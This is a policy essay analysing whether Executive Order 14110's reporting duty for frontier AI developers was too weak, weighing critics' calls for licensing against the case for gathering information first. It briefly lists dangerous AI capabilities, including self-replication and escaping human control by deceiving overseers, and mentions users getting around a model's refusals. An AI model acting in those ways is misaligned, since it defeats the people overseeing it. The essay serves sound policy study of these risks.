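# Was Executive Order 14110 Too Weak to Constrain Frontier AI Developers?

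## What the order required and what "too weak" means

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's broadest action on artificial intelligence. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages, mostly with instructions to federal agencies on subjects ranging from civil rights to foreign aid. One short passage, section 4.2(a), applied directly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In it, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require those companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Safety advocates and some lawyers objected that this reporting duty left developers free to train and release whatever they liked. Others replied that a president could hardly have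 done more, and that a government has to know what an industry is doing before it can regulate it.

### What a president can order a company to do

An executive order is a written command from the president to the officials who work under him. It does not by itself bind private companies. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains that an order has legal effect only where the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off the effects of a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. In April 2020, by contrast,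 President Trump relied on an act of Congress when he directed the Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry plants running through the pandemic. Orders are also weak because a new president can generally revoke those of earlier presidents.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act (DPA), the same statute behind the meat order. Congress passed it in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, to give the president control over industry similar to what the executive branch had in World War II. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, describe an act that began with seven titles and lost four of them in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to fix wages and prices. Three titles survive. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts that the national defense needs and to perform them ahead of other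 work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Title VII contains definitions and separate powers, including the power to collect information under section 705. The third surviving title, on loans and purchases to expand production, plays little part here. Over the decades Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and Biden's order invoked both defense and infrastructure.

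Biden cited the DPA as a whole, without naming a section. The law firm Covington, writing within days of the signing, judged section 705 the most relevant provision. It allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and willful refusal is a crime. An earlier president had delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, mostly uses it to survey industries the military depends on, as Neenan and Nicastro note.

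Section 705 requires officials to first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no other agency already holds adequate data. The government may not publish information that a company asks to keep confidential unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. Outsiders could therefore never expect to read the developers' reports, and anyone assessing what the reporting duty achieved must rely mostly on indirect evidence.

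### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The duty fell on companies that were developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model with a broad range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such abilities counts even if safeguards block their use, for example if the public version refuses to guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

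The order used training computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities, because nobody can observe the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The reporting duty applied above 10^26 training operations until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. Covington expected most AI systems to fall outside the duty.

First, a developer had to report any ongoing or planned activity to train, develop or produce a dual-use foundation model, along with the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process. Officials could therefore learn of a model before it was built. But the interim threshold covered a model that "was trained" above the limit, and the past tense fits badly with a duty to report plans. A developer could have argued that it did not have to report until the training run had passed the threshold.

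The order also required developers to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, and what they had done to protect them. Protection matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards. But the order set no minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor security could comply by reporting it accurately.

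The third item was the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws in a model by attacking or misusing it. These reports were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, and Biden gave NIST 270 days to write it, which ran to 26 July 2024. Until the guidance arrived, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on a set of named dangers:

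- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for people outside governments
- discovering software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation by the model

Companies also had to describe what they had done about the red-teaming results. Covington described the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting, but the wording supports a reporting requirement much more clearly. The interim clause covers testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had done no testing would have had little to report.

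The last reporting requirement covered hardware, and it applied even to those who trained no models. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim definition was a set of machines in a single data center, joined by very fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in under twelve days. These reports gave the government some warning of where a very large model could come from, even if its developer reported nothing.

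Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose these requirements, and developers then had to keep reporting "on an ongoing basis". Reports were to go to "the Federal Government", and Covington pointed out that the order didn't name an agency or office to receive them. The neighboring subsections told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of certain foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Those rules rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and covered only foreign transactions.

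### Telling the government and asking its permission

Under pre-approval, also called licensing, a developer must apply to an authority, which can refuse, and may not train or release the model until the authority agrees. Under section 4.2(a), a developer had to submit a report but could continue its work. The section set no waiting period and no standard for a model to meet, and it gave no official a decision to make.

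If a developer's own tests showed that a new model gave a novice real help in making a pathogen, section 4.2(a) required the developer to report that result and describe any measures it had taken in response. The developer could then release the model the next day without breaching the section, although another law might have prohibited the release.

Another part of Title VII of the DPA does contain a permission-like power, which Congress wrote specifically for foreign investment. Neenan and Nicastro explain that when a foreign buyer proposes to acquire an American company, a committee of agencies may review the deal for 45 days and investigate for up to 45 more. The president then normally has 15 days to decide, and he can block the purchase if it threatens national security. The information a buyer files leads to a decision on whether the deal can proceed, but a frontier developer's report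 did not lead to any particular action.

The reports could still have been useful. An official who knows about a planned training run can call the company, warn another agency or go to Congress. Developers who know that someone will read their test results may test more carefully, or they may test less so that they have less to report. Whether a reporting requirement constrains developers depends on what happens after they report, which the order's text cannot settle.

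### The dates

- 21 July 2023: seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it on his first day in office, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

The order was in force for 448 days. If the Commerce Department had started the reporting duty on its deadline, the duty could have run for 358 of them. Trump also told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind or replace it as appropriate. He left one part in place, the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which was the legal basis for the cloud rules. He reported that the emergency remained in effect in a March 2025 letter to Congress, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful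 Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

The July commitments covered some of the same ground three months before the order. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to invest in protecting unreleased weights, and to share information on managing risks with governments and one another. The promise to run tests went further than section 4.2(a) of the order, which dealt only with reporting them. But the companies did not promise to give the government advance notice of training runs or to tell it where their computing clusters were, and the commitments did not bind companies that had not made them. An effect of the order itself should therefore be sought in these gaps.

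### Claims that the evidence can test

"Too weak" is several complaints at once, and some of them could be true while others are false. They come apart as follows.

1. The duty reached too few developers. Estimates of the computation behind particular models can go a long way towards settling this, with some error where a company keeps its figures private.
2. Refusal cost too little. The answer depends on the penalties in the statute, the size of the companies and whether the government could have gone to court to force an answer.
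3. Officials could not act on what they learned. To test this, one looks for a legal power that an alarming report would have set in motion.
4. The rules came too late. The deadlines of 90 and 270 days give a measure for the Commerce Department's record, and the revocation gives a hard end date.
5. Too few staff could read the reports. Biden made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so any money for reading them had to come from Congress or from existing budgets.
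6. Developers behaved as they would have anyway. This is the hardest claim to test, since it requires a guess about a world without the order, and the July 2023 promises mean that good conduct afterwards proves rather little.

How much one claim matters also depends on the others. If no model crossed the threshold, the size of the penalty hardly matters for the models of those years. If officials had no power to act, hiring more people to read the reports would have made the government better informed but perhaps achieved nothing else.

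Biden's order could have been too weak for its purpose and still have been the strongest the courts would have upheld. In that case, the complaint is against Congress, which alone could have passed a licensing law. If the DPA or another statute did allow a president to require approval or to halt a training run, the weakness was Biden's choice, and his reasons for it need examining.

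## What critics said the order left developers free to do

On 30 October 2023, before the text of the order was public, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, welcomed it as a start and objected that companies would still be free to do largely as they pleased. He had only the fact sheet, a summary that the White House released first, and he hedged his reading for that reason. His main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

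1. A developer must give the government the results of its own safety tests.
2. It owes the same report whether the results are good or bad.
3. Nobody in government has to approve the model before release.
4. So a developer that finds clear risks in its model can still release it, as long as it reports them.

Marcus compared this with the regulation of new drugs. Before the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, it looks for evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and paperwork alone isn't enough. He had argued in the Senate for a similar process for AI and wanted independent scientists to review the models.

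The published text supports Marcus on his central point, since section 4.2(a) requires reports but doesn't call for any decision based on them. He also expected companies to argue that their products were not risky enough to count, but this smaller worry turned out to matter less. Under the interim rule, the Commerce Department was to require reports for any model above the compute threshold, so a developer could hardly avoid reporting such a model by calling it harmless. The engineer Missy Cummings pointed out to Marcus that the duty covered only foundation models and would miss, for example, many driverless cars. That gap matters for road safety, but frontier developers make general-purpose models, which fit the definition.

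### Whether models had to be safe before release

Marcus had also asked whether the government would receive test results before or after a product's release. The White House appeared to answer this in its fact sheet, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order*, which claimed the measures would ensure that AI systems are "safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". National Public Radio, in Michigan Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI* (2023), and Axios, in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), likewise reported that companies had to share their results before releasing a system. The advocacy group Accountable Tech applauded the order's "premarket testing requirements" in its *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023). Paul Scharre, of the security think tank CNAS (2023), expected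 the reports and NIST's testing standards together to ensure rigorous testing before deployment.

Section 4.2(a) does not mention release and requires reports "on an ongoing basis". The Commerce Department could have required reports before release when it worked out the details, but Biden did not tell it to. The closest wording is among the general principles, in section 2(a) of the Federal Register text, where Biden calls for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". Those principles guide federal agencies and place no duty on companies.

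After reading the whole order on 31 October, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote that a company training a model above the threshold must report the training and its safety precautions "but can do what you want". He still thought anyone worried about frontier models should prefer the order to none, because it laid a foundation for later action. He also noted that advocates of a pause would have banned training above some threshold, whereas Biden only required a report. He saw a danger that people might mistake the order for real action and drop other efforts. Accountable Tech did mistake it for real action in its statement, but the group did not drop other efforts and went on to urge Congress to legislate.

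### What would follow a bad result

Helen Toner, a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Will Henshall for *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the required safety tests. But the order did not even require tests or set a pass mark, so each developer would decide for itself whether a result was bad.

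Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, had made the order sound much firmer on television the day before Henshall's article appeared. She said companies would have to disclose their precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough", and that the department planned to hold them accountable. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told National Public Radio that companies "can't grade their own homework" and that the government would make sure they lived up to its standards.

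The order's text supports only part of this criticism. Companies had to describe what they had done about their test results, and an official who read the description could form an opinion of it. But the section does not require the Secretary to make a finding, and it attaches no consequence to an unfavorable one. It only requires her to define the technical conditions that determine who must report. Companies ran the tests themselves and, until NIST had written its guidance, also chose them, though they had to report the results.

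Officials conceded much of this at the time. In the same Michigan Public report, they said Congress would have to supply the enforcement power that was missing overall. Raimondo said much the same on 22 May 2024, in Tri States Public Radio's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* (2024). The interviewer asked whether the new AI Safety Institute, the testing body in her department, had any power to stop companies from doing things that experts believed harmful. Raimondo answered that the department was working on science and standards, and that fines or criminal penalties would need an act of Congress. She also said the department would test all of the most sophisticated models before their release. Section 4.2(a) gave the department no right to do so. The section covered "information, reports, or records", which a developer could provide without giving the government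 access to the model.

Her two statements are consistent if "accountable" in 2023 meant accountable for reporting. Mark MacCarthy wrote in Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* that, according to an administration official, the Justice Department was prepared to go to court to enforce the reporting duty. Such a court order would have made the company file the missing report but left it free to release its model. Henshall's experts disagreed about whether the DPA would also have let the president stop a release.

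### Enforcement, licensing and who could provide them

Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, started one step earlier than Marcus, with whether companies test at all. He wrote in the DC Journal that red-teaming finds dangers only if companies do it, and that the order neither required it nor set any minimum for the safety measures a company took afterwards. A developer therefore decided both how hard to look for dangers and how much to do about them. His reading is accurate. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is slightly more open to interpretation, because it refers to a model's performance in tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" as if such tests would take place, but it still doesn't order anyone to run them.

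Green-Lowe also complained that the government could not block sales of computing power to foreign customers. His example was Falcon 180B, a large language model that the United Arab Emirates trained on computers rented from Amazon. He was right about that too, except that Biden told the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud companies cut off foreign resellers who refused to report their customers' large training runs. Resellers that reported the runs could go on selling. Green-Lowe's objection that Biden had told agencies merely to "consider" making rules is weaker, because his example was about visas for skilled workers. For developers' reports, the order says that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" them.

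Unlike most of the critics, Green-Lowe argued that Biden had shown in the order itself how to do better. Section 4.4(b) dealt with companies that make DNA to order, which someone could use to build a pathogen. Biden asked for a framework for screening DNA orders and told agencies that fund life-science research to require the laboratories they fund to buy from suppliers who follow it. Green-Lowe wanted something similar for the other risks of advanced AI. But a funding condition works on people who need federal grants, and frontier developers raised their money elsewhere. For them the closer equivalent would have been a condition on government purchases. The law professor Gary Marchant thought such conditions could spread. He said in Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say* that companies often apply everywhere what the government requires as a customer.

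The fullest demand for licensing came on 25 October 2023, five days before the order. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a joint letter from the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice, backed a federal licensing system like the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. Developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had shown that it was safe and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. Independent evaluators would look for dangers ranging from bias to help with weapons of mass destruction, and a new federal body would run the scheme. In March the Institute had gone further and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. Section 4.2(a) falls far short of either proposal. But the two groups addressed their October letter to leading members of Congress, and it is not evidence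 that they thought a president could create a licensing system alone.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was friendlier to the order. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, praised the attention to labor, privacy and civil rights, and said that strong enforcement would now be key because companies would try to set a "self-regulatory tone". She did not identify any provision as too weak. Her organization's position is clearer from a framework it had published in August with Accountable Tech and the privacy group EPIC, which would require companies to prove that their systems are not harmful, a requirement that Section 4.2(a) did not impose.

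The word "toothless" comes from Caitlin Seeley George (2023) of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group. She feared that agencies would "do the bare minimum" while landlords, employers and the police went on using discriminatory AI. She complained that on policing, Biden had mainly asked for reports, when she wanted limits. She also wanted bans on AI decisions in hiring, sentencing and military action. Her argument has the same form as Marcus's, but she was criticizing other parts of the order, not its rules for frontier models.

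Most critics wanted Congress to act. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said White House measures were no substitute for regulation and legislation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said executive orders are limited. Wilkins quoted both men in Common Dreams. In Scientific American, the legal scholar Daniel Ho called the order a very important advance but also wanted legislation. MacCarthy came closer to blaming Biden, writing that outside national security the order relied too much on voluntary measures and did not "push the legal envelope". He exempted the reporting duty from that complaint, but John Villasenor, in the same Brookings collection, objected to the duty as a troubling expansion of the Defense Production Act.

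### What the text left to the developer

Critics focused on model release, but the wording left at least five decisions to developers. Other parts of the order covered the same subjects, mostly by asking officials for guidance or a report.

Marcus said the order left developers free to release a model after bad test results. In section 4.4(a), Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to report by 27 April 2024 on how AI might assist chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to recommend ways of regulating the training, deployment, publication or use of risky models. The Secretary could have recommended a rule on release in that report but could not have imposed one. Biden came closer to a binding rule in section 4.3, where he told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. Such a mandate would apply to the owners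 and operators of infrastructure, so a developer could still offer the same model to everybody else.

Developers also chose which tests to run. The interim list of dangers included biological weapons but left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the deception of human overseers, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered all of these. Until NIST issued its guidance, a developer that had measured how much its model helped someone make a nerve agent could have argued that it did not have to report the result. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing models on several of the missing dangers, but the order did not require developers to use those tools.

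Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) warned in *Red Teaming AI* that loosely defined tests let companies certify their own products. A model can look free of discrimination because nobody asked the red team to look for it. A team of engineers from a rival company will find different flaws from a team of patients' advocates. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a successful attack, which is hard when the output is a recipe for a weapon that nobody can safely try out. NIST's guidance might have settled some of these questions, but the order did not require anyone independent to check the answers.

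Developers could also decide how well to protect their model weights. Biden did ask NIST to extend its existing guidance on secure software to dual-use foundation models, but companies could have used this only as a benchmark and would not have been required to meet it.

None of these critics said much about how developers used models internally. A developer could use an unreleased model to work on its own software or research without reporting how. Officials would at least have known that the model existed, because developers had to report training a model and possessing its weights, even if they never released it. The Homeland Security report was also to cover the "use" of models, but only in connection with weapons.

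The fifth decision, publishing the weights, is the hardest to reverse, since anyone may have copied them by the time the developer changes its mind. Biden acknowledged in section 4.6 that people can strip the safeguards from a published model, and he ordered a public consultation and a report with recommendations, due on 26 July 2024. In the meantime, a developer had to report who possessed its weights and how it protected them. A developer that had published its weights could comply by reporting that anyone might have them and that it did not protect them.

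### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose that in March 2024 a developer has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and that the Commerce Department has put the reporting duty into effect on time. The company recruits volunteers with no laboratory training and asks them to plan how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Half may use the model, and the other half may use only the internet. Specialists score the plans without knowing who wrote them, and the volunteers with the model do far better.

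| The order obliged the company to | The order did not oblige it to |
|---|---|
| report the training run and how it secured it | ask for permission to train |
| report the result of this test | run the test, or let outsiders repeat it |
| describe any safety measures it took in response | take any, or show that they worked |
| report who held the weights and how it protected them | keep the weights private |
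| go on reporting | delay release, warn the public or stop using the model itself |

The company could not withhold the result by calling it minor, because the interim clause covers "any" test it has conducted related to lowering the barrier to biological weapons. This is the strongest part of the duty. But the section sets no deadline for the report, so unless the Commerce Department set an early one, the company could release the model before reporting. The company would also comply if it trained the model to refuse questions about pathogens and described this in its report, even if a determined user could get around the refusals in an afternoon.

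Officials who read the report could ask the company to wait, but the company could refuse. They could also pass the result to Homeland Security for its study of weapons threats. The order's most practical obstacle to an attacker would have been the screening of DNA purchases, which was not yet in place in March 2024. The screening framework was due on 27 April, and the funding agencies then had another 180 days to make it a condition of their grants. Even after that, a buyer without federal money would be screened only if the supplier screened all its customers.

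A developer that suspects its model could help a novice but decides not to run the trial has no result to report under the interim clause. It must still report the model and the security around it, but officials would learn less from this developer than from one that ran the trial.

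## The argument for gathering information before making rules

In the example of the biological-weapons trial, officials who read an alarming report could do little more than ask the developer to wait. A defender of the order would answer that in 2023 those officials could not have said which test results should stop a release, and had to learn this before anyone wrote it into law. Helen Toner, who found it unclear what would follow a failed test, also described the thinking behind the order sympathetically. She told Henshall that a few companies were building very sophisticated systems while telling the government that they didn't know what the systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous. She called that "kind of crazy" and summed up the government's reply as "you have to tell us more". She thought it was now up to Congress to act, because the White House could produce only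 a tentative first version of some of these measures.

The argument for gathering information first doesn't depend on Biden's motives. Toner had attended a briefing where a senior official said Biden had told his team to find every lever and pull them all. So Biden may have ordered reports because he thought they were the most he could order, not because he preferred them to rules. But the argument would also apply to a Congress that had the power to license AI models and was deciding whether to use it.

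### What a licensing standard would have rested on

A licensing authority has to decide which models need a license, what to test them for and which results should lead to a refusal, and in 2023 nobody had good answers. Paul Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to define the models dangerous enough to cover, and he called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who were open to licensing, offered a definition of frontier AI but conceded that it was too imprecise for regulators to use. They also wrote that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

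The field's youth was part of the trouble, but Anderljung and colleagues also gave reasons that time alone would not remove. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real this effect is. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and its abilities can grow after release. Users found that some models answer much better when asked to reason step by step, and a model with access to a calculator or a search engine can do things it could not do alone. A model could therefore pass a licensing test and fail it six months later, with no change to its weights, because somebody had found a better way to use it.

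*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives an example of how quickly a written standard can become outdated. Within nine months of the order, Meta had released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that beat its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. The newer model had too few parameters to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A licensing law that copied the definition could therefore have covered Llama 2 but not the smaller model that outperformed it.

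Some critics had proposed to get around this by making developers prove that their models were safe. That moves the work from the government to the company, but the test is still missing. If nobody knows what would count as proof, the authority must either refuse everyone or accept whatever the companies offer.

The argument for gathering information first is much weaker for security. An official doesn't need to know what a model can do to require decent protection against theft. Anderljung and colleagues listed security measures among the possible requirements for a license to develop a model. Biden could cite the state of testing to explain why he set no pass mark for red-team results, but not why he set no minimum security standard.

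### What the reports could buy

Reporting cost developers little. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. If a company spent $50 million on a model and $500,000 on staff to write the reports (both figures are illustrative), reporting would add one percent to the cost. NTIA thought monitoring in general could burden smaller companies and expose proprietary information. The burden on smaller companies was hardly a concern here, since they were not training models with 10^26 operations. But Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that companies worried about trade secrets might build models of similar performance while keeping the computation under the reporting threshold.

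Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the compute threshold when the order came out. He expected many people to argue that government should regulate only particular uses of AI, and replied that nobody can write such rules for abilities that nobody can predict. The threshold picked out the few laboratories that needed special oversight, and Hammond called this "the light-touch approach". His argument supports treating the largest models differently, but it does not show that requiring only reports from their developers is enough, since a licensing law could use the same threshold.

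Before the order, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments were failing to keep up with AI partly because they lacked detailed and timely information about it. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, which was later among the companies that made the July 2023 commitments. They predicted that without better monitoring, companies would release systems that surprised officials, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They wanted governments to do much of the measuring themselves, because this would build a staff who understood the technology and could advise other agencies.

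One of their examples suggests that measurement can change what companies do even without a rule. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial computer vision systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM, whose systems were among those examined, responded by updating them. The following year NIST published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. But these results were public, and customers and journalists could compare the companies. Frontier developers could ask the government to keep their reports confidential, so a company with bad results had much less reason to fear for its reputation.

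In another respect, the order went further than Whittlestone and Clark had. They did not want governments to seek privileged access to corporate information. They generally imagined officials studying systems that any customer could buy, though they allowed that companies and governments might share confidential information about security threats. Biden required developers to report training runs for unreleased models, so the reporting duty looks strong compared with the 2021 proposal.

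Defenders also hoped that the developers' reports would give Congress facts to use in writing laws. Officials could have told committees in general terms what they were learning. But Biden did not instruct the Commerce Department to pass the reports to Congress, and he asked for the order's studies of weapons risks and open weights to be sent to him.

### Where disclosure stops being enough

Whittlestone and Clark expected measuring AI and restricting it to go together, and they did not name a point at which governments should move from the first to the second. Officials who can measure a system's bias or robustness can check whether it obeys rules on them, and Whittlestone and Clark mentioned the European Union's proposed AI law as a case where this would help. Monitoring can also show officials where they may need new rules.

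Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could immediately encourage safety standards and consider requiring more information. They expected voluntary compliance with the standards to be insufficient for frontier models, and described an authority that could fine companies or keep them off the market. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They doubted that models already in use had such dangerous capabilities, and feared that licensing those models could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

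The argument in "Frontier AI Regulation" is close to a defense of what Biden did three months later. The paper even mentioned 10^26 operations, the threshold he would adopt, as an estimate of a training run larger than any up to then. However, its plan had three parts: standards, information for regulators, and a means of making companies comply with the standards. For frontier developers, Biden made a start on the first two but not the third. The paper also explained that a license to release a model might come too late, because a thief can steal the model before release and a company can use it internally or try it out on a small scale. It therefore suggested that the most dangerous models might need a license for development as well.

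Even people who want governments to be able to stop AI development put reporting first. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments, at a minimum, require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protect employees who speak out. Otherwise, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Section 4.2(a) of the order covered computing clusters and some test results but mentioned neither incidents nor whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* also says governments should intervene before models can directly cause a catastrophe or automate AI research.

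*The Closing Window* also describes AI threat modeling as still in its infancy and says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. This supports the defenders' claim about 2023, because if the tests were still unreliable three years later, they could hardly have been the basis for a licensing system then. But it also counts against waiting, because a government that refuses to make rules until it has good tests may wait a very long time. AI capabilities grew enormously over those three years while the tests remained inadequate.

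### The second stage that Biden planned

Besides reporting, Biden wanted recommendations on regulation. He asked for them in the reports he had ordered on weapons risks and on published weights, and he wanted those on weapons risks to cover requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails. Both reports appeared in 2024.

Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished its 24-page report in late April, close to the deadline, but the department made it public only on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the fullest account of the recommendations. The office wanted criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as the genetic sequences that make a pathogen dangerous, out of public databases that could be used to train AI.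 It also wanted the government to write test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It proposed a standard framework for outside parties to test models before release and for developers to report hazards afterwards.

The proposed thresholds fit the information-first argument well, because six months after the order, the government's own weapons specialists were still recommending that someone define what counted as a failing answer. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said frontier developers wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The recommendation closest to what the critics wanted, a framework for testing before release, would have built on the voluntary commitments of 2023. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes that the report's findings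 were not enforceable mandates. The department said only that it would explore how to put them into practice. According to the two outlets' accounts, most of the advice Biden received concerned guidance, although he had asked about regulation.

NTIA published its report on open weights on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. It concluded that the evidence was not good enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold is crossed. Possible actions included requiring a license before release, though only on significant evidence of risk.

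For each risk, officials would choose warning signs and decide beforehand how to respond to them. NTIA illustrated this with a grid for homemade weapons, based on how much training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialized master's degree could make it using materials from a supplier with no legal restrictions, the government might restrict either the models or the materials. If the suppliers were heavily regulated, it might do nothing. But if the average person could make the weapon even when suppliers were heavily regulated, the response in the grid is to restrict the models. NTIA offered the grid only as a template, but it links findings to responses, which section 4.2(a) did not do.

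NTIA also addressed the worry that published weights cannot be recalled. Companies that keep their weights private usually reach a new capability first, so officials can study those closed models to get some warning of what open models will be able to do later. NTIA called this lead time the "policymaking runway". It recommended that the government require audits of some closed models where it had the authority, and set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are published. The plan gives the reporting duty a purpose, since officials would get this warning only if they knew what the closed models could do.

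However, the government may have little time to study a dangerous capability before it spreads. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and Anderljung and colleagues note that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. If the first company to reach a dangerous capability publishes its model's weights, the government will have no time at all. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released the model, and that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

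### When waiting beats a rule now

Waiting for better information is a good choice if the later rules actually arrive and the harm in the meantime is either small or something those rules can undo. The following example shows how much each condition matters, using illustrative numbers whose units could be billions of dollars.

Suppose Congress has two options over a two-year period. It can pass a crude licensing rule now, which prevents half of the harm from new models but causes a loss of 10 units a year by delaying useful products. Or it can collect reports for a year, which imposes a negligible burden, and then pass a better rule that prevents 90 percent of the harm and causes a loss of only 4 units a year from delays. The table gives the total loss from harm and delay over both years.

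| Harm from each year's new models, without a rule | Crude rule in both years | Reports, then the better rule | Reports, then no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 units | 60 | 48 | 80 |
| 40 units, and the first year's harm repeats in the second | 80 | 88 | 120 |

At 10 units of harm, waiting is better even if Congress never passes the better rule, because the crude rule's burden exceeds the harm it prevents. At 40 units, waiting is better only if the chance that Congress passes the better rule is above 62.5 percent. The bottom row covers irreversible harm, as when a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model and people go on misusing it. Here the crude rule is better even if Congress is certain to pass the better one, because the better rule would come too late for the first year's models.

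The example assumes that Congress keeps the crude rule for both years, which favors waiting. If Congress could replace the crude rule with the better one after a year, the total in the middle row would fall to 38 units, less than the 48 from waiting. A plan commissioned by the US government and described in Claims Journal's *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) would similarly begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain. The government would use the time gained to build up its ability to regulate, and a new agency and a full legal regime would follow.

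Defenders of waiting can reply that a ban prevents people from gathering some of the evidence needed to improve it, which was NTIA's reason for not prohibiting the publication of weights. That is less true of a license that lets most models through. They can also reply that governments seldom loosen rules. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected even to Biden's reporting duty because, he argued, such requirements tend to become more burdensome over time. If Ng was right, a crude rule would probably have stayed crude or become worse, and the table's assumption is fair.

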